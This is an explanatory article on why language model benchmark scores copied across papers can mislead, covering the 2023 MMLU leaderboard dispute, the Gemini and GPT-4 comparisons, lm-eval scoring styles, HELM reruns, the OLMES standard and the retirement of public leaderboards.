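# Making language model results comparable across papers: copied numbers and mismatched evaluation settings

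## What a benchmark score depends on, and the 2023 disputes over MMLU

Researchers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Many test only their own model and copy the rest of the scores from other publications, which may have used a different prompt, number of worked examples or scoring code. Copying saves time and money, but these differences can result in the wrong model ranking first.

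Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a 2023 case in which the ranking of two models depended on the program used to run the benchmark. The models were Meta's LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The benchmark was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. LLaMA scored 7.8 percentage points higher than Falcon with one program and 3.9 points lower with another. The models and questions were the same each time, and only the evaluation setup differed, meaning everything else that affects a score.

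### From a question to a score

An MMLU question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. One question asks how glucose gets into muscle cells, and the correct option names a kind of protein transporter. A language model takes in text, called the prompt, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Whoever runs the test has to decide what prompt to send and how to turn the probabilities into an answer that can be marked right or wrong.

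The prompt contains the question, usually the options, and often a line of instruction. It may also contain solved examples, called shots, so a 5-shot prompt has five and a 0-shot prompt has none. Shots show the model what form an answer should take, which makes it less likely to give something other than one of the options. Testers usually run MMLU with five shots.

A program can score the reply without letting the model write anything. It reads off the probability that the model gives to each permitted answer and takes the highest. In MMLU-style scoring the model sees the options labelled A to D, and the permitted answers are the four letters. In cloze scoring the model sees only the question, and the program compares the probabilities of the answer texts themselves. An answer text runs over several tokens, t₁ to tₙ, so the program adds up logarithms:

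log P(answer | prompt) = Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Each extra token adds another negative term to the sum, so long answers start at a disadvantage. Some programs compensate by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, and that choice alone can change which option wins. Suppose a three-token option gets a probability of 0.3 at every token and a ten-token option gets 0.5 at every token. The sums are about −3.6 and −6.9, so the short option wins. If the program divides by the number of tokens, the averages are about −1.2 and −0.7, and the long option wins.

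The alternative is to have the model write a reply. The score then also depends on the decoding settings, which govern how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. A temperature above zero adds chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, and some methods sample many replies and use the most common answer. Code then has to find the answer in the text, and it can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer is badly phrased. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, had to add an instruction for Anthropic's Claude 3 to answer with a single letter, because it kept replying in full sentences. Comparing probabilities would have avoided this problem, but Anthropic's API for Claude 3 does not return them.

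### The precedent in machine translation

Translation researchers had met the same problem years earlier with BLEU, their standard automatic score, which measures how many short word sequences in a system's output also occur in a human reference translation. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, argued that the name covers a family of methods. Before counting, a program has to split both texts into words, and it may also lower-case them or break up compounds. Post scored one system's output from a 2017 translation competition under several common configurations. The German-to-English score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0, and the average range over twelve language directions was about one point, more than the improvement many papers claimed. Post also checked which configuration seven well-cited papers had used, but this remained unclear for four of them.

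Post's remedy was a scoring tool, SacreBLEU. It fetches the reference translations itself, splits them in one fixed way, and prints a short line recording the settings for authors to paste into their papers. A shared tool had already worked well in English grammatical parsing, where researchers had compared scores across papers for decades without trouble because they all used the same scoring program with the same settings file.

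In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) annotated 769 translation papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020. Papers rarely copied scores before 2015, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. Of the papers from those two years, 38.5% declared one method better than another although the systems had used different data, and 17.4% (38 papers) combined five faults: they relied on BLEU alone, copied at least some of the scores, did not use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test, and compared systems built on different data.

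To show how far a copied score could mislead, Marie and colleagues took translations from two 2020 systems and varied only the text processing before scoring. The Japanese-to-English score rose from 25.5 to as much as 27.8, and the Chinese-to-English score from 36.6 to 39.5. They also pointed out that testing whether a difference could be due to chance requires the outputs of both systems, which a copied score doesn't include. Their guideline rules out comparisons with copied scores unless the comparison is unavoidable and a shared tool guarantees that both scores were computed identically. Marie returned to the subject in a 2022 blog post, *Comparing the uncomparable to claim the state of the art*. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) cites the post in its own advice against copying scores.

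Post varied BLEU settings that apply after the system has finished translating. A language model's score depends more on the evaluation settings, because the prompt also changes the model's output.

### Three programs for one test

The MMLU dispute began on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The leaderboard ran on the Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), software from the non-profit lab EleutherAI that runs many benchmarks on many models with shared code. In June 2023, users complained in a discussion thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, that the LLaMA models scored far lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Falcon-40B ranked above them on MMLU, and some users suspected that the code was responsible.

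Hugging Face responded by running eight models through three programs: the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, which Meta had adapted for its LLaMA paper; Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models); and the January 2023 version of lm-eval. All three used 5-shot prompts with the same examples, though not necessarily in the same order.

The three prompts looked almost alike. The prompt in the original code opened with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a named subject. HELM kept that line, with an extra space, and added "Question:" before the question. The lm-eval prompt also used "Question:", but it left out the subject line and added "Choices:" above the options.

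The scoring differed much more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token. HELM checked whether the token the model would actually produce was the correct letter. Suppose the model ranks the right letter above the other three but gives a higher probability to an unrelated word, such as "Zygote" in Hugging Face's example. The original code marks the answer correct, but HELM marks it wrong. The lm-eval method showed the model the lettered options, as in MMLU-style scoring, but compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together, much as cloze scoring does.

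The results, in per cent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Later models have since overtaken all of these, and the scores now matter only as a record of the measurement. LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points (63.6 to 55.8) under the original MMLU code and by 6.6 under HELM, but Falcon-40B leads by 3.9 (52.7 to 48.8) under lm-eval.

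A paper that measured Falcon with the original code and copied LLaMA's score from an lm-eval table would report 55.8 against 48.8, a Falcon lead of 7.0 points. When the original code runs both models, LLaMA leads by nearly the same margin. A paper that did the reverse, taking LLaMA's score from the original code and Falcon's from lm-eval, would report a LLaMA lead of 10.9 points. All four scores are correct outputs of the programs that produced them, and all four are called "5-shot MMLU".

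Scores from one program can't be converted to another's by adding a constant, because the differences in the table vary by model. Moving from the original code to lm-eval lowers LLaMA-65B's score by 14.8 points and Falcon-40B's by only 3.1, while it raises Falcon-7B's by 9.6. The weakest models score close to 25%, the level expected from random guessing, under the original code, but all reach at least 33% under lm-eval. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models shrinks from 38 points to 19.

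The original code and HELM agree to within 2.4 points on every model, even though their prompts are not identical and HELM is stricter about stray words. This makes the scoring of whole answers the most likely cause of the large differences. The study does not quite prove this, because the lm-eval prompt also differed, and users in *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* had found a fault in how lm-eval split the prompt and the answer into tokens. One of them estimated that the fault lowered scores by around 5 points on average for models based on LLaMA, and reported that LLaMA-65B reached 63.7 with newer code. Nobody in either discussion worked out how much of the 14.8 points came from each of the two causes.

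One participant in the thread cited results from a further setup, independent code that gave LLaMA-65B about 63 and Falcon-40B only 49. Someone from the leaderboard's side objected that this code also departed from the original, because it scored generated text instead of comparing the probabilities of the options.

Hugging Face did not settle in principle which program was right. It considered choosing the one that gave the highest average score, on the grounds that this brings out the most ability in the models, but recognized that restricting a model to four letters is itself a form of help, and perhaps too much help for weak models. Contributors to lm-eval rewrote its MMLU code to follow the original implementation and match its numbers, and Hugging Face reran the models and updated the leaderboard. This made the leaderboard comparable with Meta's published figures but did not correct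 papers that had already copied the old scores.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

When Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023, it compared MMLU scores obtained with different answering methods. The largest model, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.04%, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The benchmark's makers had estimated human expert accuracy at 89.8%, so Google also presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. GPT-4's score was a 5-shot result that OpenAI had published, while Gemini Ultra's came from a chain-of-thought method, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

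Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) explains how "CoT@32" works. For each question the model produces 32 chains of thought (8 in some runs). If agreement among them passes a threshold, which Google chose on a separate validation set, the program takes the answer they agree on. Otherwise it uses the model's single most probable answer, given without any reasoning. The "32" is the number of samples, not shots. Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, a critique published about a week after the launch, took it for the number of shots and described the comparison as 32-shot Gemini against 5-shot GPT-4. Since an informed critic misread the label, other readers probably did too.

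The report gives both models' scores under each method. With the 32-sample method, Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%, 2.75 points above GPT-4's 87.29%, which Google measured through OpenAI's API in November 2023. At 5-shot, Gemini scored 83.7%, 2.7 points below GPT-4's 86.4%. The advertised comparison set Gemini's 32-sample score against GPT-4's 5-shot score, which gave Gemini a lead of 3.64 points. Switching from 5-shot to the 32-sample method raised Gemini's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by 0.9.

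Mai and Liang rightly wrote that the announcement "was not a controlled comparison". The mismatch added less than a point to a lead that Gemini also held when both models used the 32-sample method. Leaving out the 5-shot comparison was more serious, because Gemini trailed there. The headline gave neither matched comparison. The 32-sample one is useful to readers who want to know what a model can do with 32 attempts and a vote, while the 5-shot one is more useful to those who will ask once and take the reply.

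Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded with its own prompting techniques, which raised GPT-4's score to 0.06 points above Gemini's. A post on Interconnects rightly objected that Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra and so could not know how much the same techniques would have helped it. The post made the same complaint about Google, but that complaint is weaker because Google was able to run GPT-4 with Google's own method and had published the result.

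The pattern continued into 2024. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, found that OpenAI had launched GPT-4o with an MMLU score of 88.7%, obtained with chain of thought, beside competitors' scores obtained without it. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the competitors' method, which cuts its lead over Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned the chain of thought but did not make clear that the other models had not used it. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 Opus against GPT-4 figures copied from March 2023, although OpenAI was offering a stronger version of GPT-4 by then. Chan considered that a small error, and from his own use still thought Claude 3 slightly the better model. He advised trusting large gaps and putting little weight on differences of under a point.

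Published scores for the same model can differ even when the stated number of shots is the same. Mai and Liang cite a 2023 evaluation by Akter and colleagues, in which Gemini Pro scored 65.22% on 5-shot MMLU. Google had reported 71.8%, also at 5-shot.

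## The 2024 advice against copying scores, and its 2026 revision

EleutherAI's researchers had been running lm-eval for three years when they published their lessons from it in May 2024. They knew the MMLU dispute firsthand because one of the three programs was theirs. Biderman and colleagues advise against copying results from other papers "unless one can verify that the same code has been used." Authors who cannot avoid copying a score should clearly mark it as copied and treat it with care.

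The rule allows copying on one condition, and a matching benchmark name and shot count are not enough to meet it, as the LLaMA scores of 2023 showed. Anyone who copies a score has to find the code that produced it.

The companion advice is that authors should ideally release their full evaluation code with the exact prompts. If they can't, the prompts alone still help a great deal. They should use the same prompts for every model in a comparison unless there is a good reason not to, avoid tuning a prompt to one model, and disclose how much prompt engineering they did. They should also release the models' outputs, so that others can recompute scores or test for significance without paying to run the models again. The rule on copying depends on this advice, because a later author can only verify that two scores came from the same code if the earlier author released it.

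### Differences that nobody notices

Two papers can report results from different tests under the same name without their authors knowing. This happens easily because many benchmarks are older than the way researchers now use them. ARC, a 2018 set of multiple-choice school science questions with a harder subset named ARC Challenge, came without a prompt for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper supplied one in 2020, using cloze scoring, and lm-eval follows it. MMLU's creators, by contrast, showed the model lettered options from the start.

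A developer who tests on both benchmarks might reasonably use the lettered format for both. Biderman and colleagues suspect that the French company Mistral AI did so, because they could not reproduce the published ARC Challenge score of its Mixtral model with cloze scoring, while MMLU-style scoring gave figures consistent with it. They later suspected the same of Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama models. Their only evidence is that the scores match, since they found no technical report that documents the choice.

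MMLU's 57 subjects have different numbers of questions. The correct score is the share of all questions answered correctly, but some testers average the 57 subject scores instead, which can change the result by several points. If a model gets 60% on a subject with 900 questions and 90% on one with 100, it has answered 63% of the questions correctly, but the average of its two subject scores is 75%. Papers often leave out which method they used, so readers have to work it out from the subject scores, if the paper includes them.

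### Disagreement about what is fair

Using identical code would not settle every dispute about how to compare models, because developers train many chat models on a particular text format. If testers use each model's own format, the models receive different inputs, and one version of the test may be easier than another. If testers use a single format for every model, they put the models trained on a different one at a disadvantage.

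Researchers also disagree about what to hold equal when comparing models. They can match the number of parameters, the training compute or the compute used per answer, and each choice pairs different models. Mixtral-8x7B passes each token through only part of its network, so a conventional model with the same number of parameters needs more compute to run, and one that needs the same compute has fewer parameters. Access to tools also makes comparison difficult, because a benchmark measures something different when a model can search the web than when it relies on memory.

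Releasing code fixes differences in evaluation settings that nobody noticed, but it does not resolve disagreements about which settings are fair. Rerunning the other model does not resolve them either, because whoever reruns it still has to choose a format and a budget. Authors can state their choice so that readers with other needs know to discount the result.

### Five models and two scoring styles

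To measure how much the scoring style matters, Biderman and colleagues ran five open models through lm-eval, all 0-shot. On ARC Challenge they compared cloze scoring with MMLU-style scoring. On MMLU they compared MMLU-style scoring with a hybrid, in which the model sees the lettered options but the program compares the probabilities of the answer texts. Switching styles meant changing two lines in lm-eval's configuration files. The scores, in per cent:

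| Model | ARC Challenge, cloze | ARC Challenge, MMLU-style | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, MMLU-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

The 95% confidence intervals are between ±2.2 and ±2.9 points on ARC Challenge and between ±0.7 and ±0.8 on MMLU, which has many more questions.

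Neither scoring style suits every model. On ARC Challenge, switching from cloze to MMLU-style scoring raises Mistral-7B's score by 22.3 points and Mixtral's by 24.6, hardly affects Llama-2-7B's, and lowers GPT-NeoX's and Falcon's to about 26%, roughly chance. Those two models reach 38% and 40% under cloze scoring, so they probably learned some of the science but can't match an answer to its letter.

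Mixtral beats Mistral-7B under both styles, by 6.6 points with cloze scoring (56.7 to 50.1) and by 8.9 with MMLU-style scoring (81.3 to 72.4). If a researcher runs Mistral-7B with MMLU-style scoring and copies Mixtral's score from a paper that used cloze scoring, Mistral-7B appears to lead by 15.7 points (72.4 to 56.7), even though it is the weaker model. With the scoring styles swapped, Mixtral appears to lead by 31.2 points (81.3 to 50.1).

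On MMLU, the same mistake distorts Mixtral's lead but doesn't reverse it. Mixtral leads by 8.5 points when both models are scored MMLU-style and by 11.4 when both are scored with the hybrid, but by 1.1 or 18.8 when the models are scored differently.

A researcher could easily make the ARC mistake. Testing a new model with lm-eval's ARC task gives a cloze score, but if the suspicion about Mistral AI is right, the score they would copy for Mixtral is MMLU-style. Based on the 0-shot figures, a new model exactly as good as Mixtral would then appear to score about 25 points lower.

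Using one scoring style throughout ranks the two Mistral models correctly, but the size of a gap still depends on the style. On ARC, Mistral-7B leads Llama-2-7B by 6.6 points under cloze scoring and by 29.6 under MMLU-style scoring, although both comparisons are matched.

Five models are a small sample, and two of them come from the same company. The experiment shows how large the effect can be, which is enough to justify the rule, but it doesn't show how often a mismatch changes a published conclusion. The 0-shot prompts may exaggerate the effect, because worked examples would have shown the weaker models what form of answer to give. Worked examples don't remove the problem, though, since the MMLU dispute was over 5-shot scores.

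### Why confidence intervals do not reveal the error

One might hope that error bars would expose a bad comparison. In the ARC example they make it look more trustworthy.

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For Mistral-7B's cloze score of 50.1%, the interval is ±2.86 points, which corresponds to about 1,170 questions. This interval estimates how much the score would vary if someone drew another set of similar questions and kept the prompt and scoring method the same. It doesn't measure the effect of changing the prompt or scoring method.

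If we treat the two scores as independent, the margin of error for their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The mixed comparison then gives 15.7 ± 3.8, a false lead about four times its margin of error. The correct comparison, under cloze scoring, gives 6.6 ± 4.0, a true lead 1.6 times its margin. A significance test would support the false lead more strongly than the true one. Adding questions would make this worse, because the interval would shrink around the same wrong difference.

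Biderman and colleagues recommend reporting intervals anyway, and lm-eval prints standard errors for most of its scores. A tester has to vary the prompt to see how much a score depends on it. Researchers in the BigScience Workshop, an open collaboration, did this with a modified copy of lm-eval and reported the spread of scores over many prompts for each task. Few others have done the same. Even then, reporting a spread would help in comparisons with a copied score only if the paper it came from had also reported one.

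### When the other model cannot be run

The obvious objection to the rule is that rerunning other people's models costs money and is sometimes impossible. When Meta published the first LLaMA models in 2023, it compared them with Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. Neither was publicly available, so Meta had to take their scores from the technical reports. Released models can also become unavailable. OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002, which researchers had used through its API, and nobody outside the company can now repeat their experiments.

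Many APIs return text without token probabilities, so outside testers cannot run cloze scoring on those models. They can either use a version of the benchmark in which the model writes its answer, which adds new sources of variation, or rely on the developer's own figure. Running a large set of benchmarks through a paid API is also expensive, and the cost is hardest on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible.

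Biderman and colleagues accept all this, so the rule covers unavoidable copying, which should be labeled. They don't blame Meta for its PaLM and Chinchilla figures, and they credit the LLaMA paper with documenting more than most, including its adjustment for answer length. For models that may disappear, they recommend publishing the outputs while the models are still running.

Saved outputs solve only part of the problem. They let another team apply new scoring code years later, much as Post rescored one translation system's output in several ways, but they don't show what the model would have written in reply to a different prompt. Researchers who need to compare against a model that is no longer available do better to run their own model under the old paper's setup, if the paper describes it in enough detail. If it doesn't, the best option is to copy the old score and mark it as copied,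 which supports only a rough comparison.

### Task versions in lm-eval

lm-eval's design makes it possible to meet the rule's condition without rerunning anything. The software separates models from tasks. A task is a benchmark together with its evaluation setup, and any supported model that can return what the task needs, whether probabilities or written text, can run it. As LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference* describes, one file can specify the dataset, the prompt template, the number and source of the worked examples, the scoring method, the rules for extracting an answer and the decoding settings.

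Each lm-eval task also has a version number, which the maintainers raise whenever a change affects scoring and which lm-eval prints beside the result. The number is meant to flag changes such as their 2023 rewrite of the MMLU code. If an earlier paper used lm-eval and gives the version, Biderman and colleagues are confident that rerunning the models with that version of the library would produce the same scores, but they still advise rerunning where possible.

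Their confidence is justified only if the other settings also match, because users can override much of a task file when they start a run. LM Evaluation Harness' *Your First Task* explains how to switch a task from lettered options to written answers by adding a suffix to the task name in the command. Readers would not see this change in a results table that omits the suffix. Users can also set the number of shots, the numerical precision and the template that wraps the prompt for a chat model at run time. In one 2024 exchange on GitHub, a user and a maintainer got different scores from the same task version with different precision and template settings. An author therefore needs the task version, the library version and the full command to copy a score safely. The harness can save a run's results and the model's individual responses and upload them to a public repository, which makes these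 details easier to share.

Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks for the UK government's testing software, uses the same idea. In a version such as 3-A, the number changes when an update breaks comparability, and the letter changes when an update alters the interface. According to Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, results are comparable when their logs show the same number. A score from version 3 of a task should therefore not be compared with one from version 4.

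### What the 2026 revision changes

The third version of the paper, from 2026, is largely rewritten. Its main text no longer lists the rule against copying as a recommended practice. The rule remains in a checklist in an appendix, along with the advice on prompts, code and outputs, so Biderman and colleagues have not withdrawn it.

The 2026 revision moves the argument from the conduct of individual authors towards the conditions they work in. It describes evaluation details as getting lost in a game of telephone, in which one group designs a benchmark, others reimplement it for new models, and each handover can introduce an undocumented change. The ARC and MMLU experiment, formerly a case study near the end, now supports this argument near the beginning. The revision still criticizes "naively comparing and transferring numbers across models' technical reports", and it calls for standards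 for what a report must disclose.

The 2026 revision also discusses incentives at more length. Developers use benchmark results to attract customers and justify investment, and they can choose flattering tasks and prompts without reporting a false number. The revision says the field has accepted that "model developers grade their own homework". A rule addressed to careful academics does little about that, so the new emphasis makes sense. But moving the rule to an appendix has a drawback, because an author deciding whether to copy a score needs a plain instruction, and many readers of the main text won't reach the checklist.

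### Whose procedure lm-eval follows

If shared software is the remedy, someone has to decide which procedure it uses. The lm-eval maintainers set out an order of preference in the project's README, LM Evaluation Harness' *Language Model Evaluation Harness*:

1. If the people who train language models widely agree on a procedure, use it.
2. Otherwise, if the benchmark has a clear and unambiguous official implementation, use that.
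3. Otherwise, if the people who evaluate language models widely agree on a procedure, use theirs.
4. If several implementations are common and there is no wide agreement, choose among them, with preference for those in papers on training models.

The maintainers describe these as guidelines that special circumstances can override. They want lm-eval's procedure to match the one other groups already use because they believe people will compare scores across papers whatever the advice, and that a shared procedure makes this less harmful. At first they also favoured the GPT-3 paper's procedures, because they built the software to compare results with that paper.

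This order is in tension with the complaint about homework, since it gives developers the first say on how to run the test. Developers could choose a format that suits their own models. In the ARC figures, a change of format raised Mistral-7B's score by more than 20 points and lowered Falcon-7B's. The first step is also hard to apply when developers don't document how they ran the test, and outsiders had to guess Mistral AI's ARC format from its scores.

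Even so, the order is defensible. The complaint is mainly that developers run the tests themselves and choose which results to publish. With lm-eval, an outsider can run the developers' procedure on every model, including their competitors' models, and can check a published score because the procedure is the same. If lm-eval used its own, purer method, a gap between its score and the developer's would be hard to interpret, because the difference in method might explain all of it. The order's weakness is that a convention may favour one family of models. Testers can guard against that by also running a second format, as Biderman and colleagues did with ARC, and reporting both scores.

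## Testing every model under one setup, from 2024 on

The main alternative to copying scores is to rerun every model under one evaluation setup, as several groups have done since 2024. This removes accidental mismatches, but the choice of setup can still determine which model ranks first, and the runs cost money.

### HELM's MMLU scores and the developers' own

In May 2024, Mai and Liang published MMLU scores for 25 models that they had run themselves with HELM. They tested all 57 subjects, gave every model the same five worked examples per subject, and had each model write the letter of its answer. They also published every prompt and response.

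They wanted one prompt for all 25 models but had to make exceptions for Anthropic's. The Claude 2 API accepted only prompts formatted as an exchange between a human and an assistant, so they reformatted the questions. Claude 3 needed an extra instruction to answer with a single letter.

Most scores came out close to the developers' figures, and the largest gap was 5.0 points. A selection, in per cent:

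| Model | Developer's figure | HELM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 77.6 | 77.8 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |

Eight of the 25 models were available to outsiders only through an API, and all eight scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored 0.5 points higher than reported on average, and only Mistral-7B scored more than 0.2 points lower. Developers of closed models may have used more favourable prompts. Another possible reason for part of the gap is that HELM tested slightly different models, since OpenAI and Google had measured GPT-4 and PaLM 2 on internal versions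 that nobody else could run.

A copied score would have favored a closed model over an open one that the researcher ran. A researcher who ran Mixtral-8x22B with HELM and copied Claude 2.1's published score would have put Claude ahead by 0.7 points (78.5 to 77.8). When HELM runs both models, Mixtral leads by 4.3 points.

### OLMES, a written standard

A leaderboard helps only with the models and benchmarks on it. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) instead described a complete setup that anyone could follow. They work mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab that trains the OLMo models.

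They began by collecting published ARC Challenge scores. Llama-3-8B scored 60.2% on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 78.6% on Meta's own model card. Both sources described the test as 25-shot, but the leaderboard used cloze scoring and Meta used MMLU-style scoring. Llama-3-8B led the older Llama-2-13B by less than a point on the leaderboard but by 11 points on Meta's card.

OLMES covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and fixes the questions, the exact prompt and five hand-picked worked examples for each. The correct answers in these examples are spread evenly across the answer letters. If a benchmark has more than 1,500 questions, OLMES generally uses a random 1,000 to save computation. Gu and colleagues argue that the choice of prompt format affects scores more than the smaller sample does.

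The standard also settles how to correct for answer length under cloze scoring, and the method depends on the benchmark. For five of them it divides the log probability by the number of characters in the answer. For three others, including ARC Challenge, it subtracts the log probability that the model gives the same answer when it has not seen the question:

score(a) = log P(a | question) − log P(a | "Answer:")

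This helps when a correct answer uses unusual words. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a log probability of −12 without the question and −7 with it, while "bathtub" has −6 and −5. "Bathtub" has the higher raw score with the question, but adding the question raised "whirlpool bath" by 5 and "bathtub" by only 1, so "whirlpool bath" has the higher corrected score. The remaining two benchmarks need no correction.

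OLMES runs every model with both scoring styles and keeps the better result, because either style alone would underrate the weaker or the stronger models. Gu and colleagues tested 15 models, and on ARC Challenge the weakest eight were close to chance with MMLU-style scoring but above it with cloze scoring. Llama-3-70B got 93.7% with MMLU-style scoring and 69.0% with cloze. They also followed one OLMo model through training and found that it could handle lettered options only after about 400 billion tokens.

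A drawback of this rule is that two scores in the same column may come from different styles. Llama-2-7B's 54.2% on ARC Challenge is a cloze score and Llama-2-13B's 67.3% is an MMLU-style score, so the 13-point gap partly reflects the larger model's ability to answer by letter. Gu and colleagues mark the style used for each score, and anyone who copies a score should copy the mark too.

Some of the choices in OLMES are conventions that another careful group might reject. For MMLU, for example, it averages the 57 subject scores, as Meta does, though Gu and colleagues found that this made little difference. OLMES covers only multiple-choice questions for base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. It doesn't cover written reasoning or tasks that need tools.

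### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's leaderboard was the largest attempt to run everyone's models in one way. The company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the leaderboard began when an internal team tried to reproduce published results and found it almost impossible. Hugging Face ran every model on the same hardware with one frozen version of lm-eval, which kept the scores comparable with each other. But lm-eval continued to change, and people who ran a newer version got results that no longer matched the leaderboard's.

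By June 2024 the company had tested about 7,500 models and decided to start again. The best models had reached human level on several old benchmarks, some models had probably been trained on the test questions, and some tests contained mistakes. The second version used six harder benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. EleutherAI helped update lm-eval for it, and the new code could wrap prompts in each chat model's own format.

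Hugging Face also changed how it averaged scores, rescaling each benchmark so that chance performance counted as 0 and a perfect result as 100. This can change which model ranks higher, even when both take the same tests under the same setup. Suppose one model scores 52% on a two-option test and 0% on a written test, and another scores 40% and 10%. The first model has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But guessing would score 50% on the two-option test, so 52% becomes 4 and 40% becomes 0. The averages are then 2 and 5, and the second model ranks higher.

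The second version lasted less than a year. In March 2025 the Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement and recommended a list of specialized leaderboards run by other groups. One user complained in reply that people who train their own models no longer had official figures to compare with. Hugging Face now lists the project, which evaluated more than 11,000 models, as archived. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the company has since launched a system that gathers results from the pages where developers publish their models. Gathering scores takes less computation than producing them, but it doesn't ensure that they came from the same setup.

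According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards will also take no new evaluations, and volunteers have maintained the software as best they can since June 1, 2026. The old scores are still comparable with each other, but anyone who wants to add a new model has to run HELM themselves, and some of the older models may no longer be available through their APIs by then.

### When the same settings favour one model

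Hugging Face replaced its first leaderboard partly because of mistakes in its tests, including one in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The program stopped reading a model's reply at the first colon, so models that introduced their solution with a colon had the solution cut off, while terse models were unaffected. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K but later did respectably on much harder mathematics. The rule was the same for every model, so checking that the settings matched would not have revealed the mistake.

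This is the main objection to a uniform setup, and it applies to decoding settings and stopping rules as much as to chat formats. Authors who rerun a rival model can also handicap it, perhaps without meaning to, because they choose the settings and know their own model best.

*dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually good test of how much evaluation settings matter, because it prints its rerun scores beside the published ones. The paper studies diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. These models have more decoding settings than ordinary ones, including the number of blanks and how many the model fills at each step. Xue and colleagues ran four rival models with one fixed scheme instead of the settings each developer recommended.

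Of 18 rerun scores, 12 were lower than the published figure, five were higher and one was the same. The median difference was about two points. LLaDA-8B, whose developers had used nearly the same decoding scheme as the rerun, had the smallest gaps, with none of its four scores differing by more than 1.9 points. This suggests that the code was sound and that most of the larger gaps came from differences in settings.

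Two scores on programming tests fell by about 13 points in Xue and colleagues' tests. Dream-7B fell from 57.9% to 44.5% on HumanEval. Its developers had sampled with a temperature and used a separate program to clean up the code before testing it. Dream-Coder-7B fell from 75.9% to 62.4% on MBPP. Its developers had given no worked examples and used a 378-problem version of the benchmark, while Xue and colleagues gave three examples and used 500 problems. Neither MBPP score is wrong, but they come from different sets of questions under the same name.

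The reruns affect the paper's main claim. The largest new model, dQwen3.5-9B, had the best score on four of seven benchmarks when Xue and colleagues ran everything. Two of the four leads disappear if the rivals keep their published scores:

| Benchmark | dQwen3.5-9B | Best rival, rerun | That rival's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.98 | 74.91 (Dream-7B) | 77.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 59.15 | 57.93 (Dream-Coder-7B) | 60.4 |

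Both leads were tiny to begin with, at one problem out of 1,319 on GSM8K and two out of 164 on HumanEval+. A cautious reader would call both ties. The lead on MMLU is safer, because dQwen3.5-9B's 74.6% beats both of Dream-7B's scores, 71.5% in the rerun and 69.5% as published.

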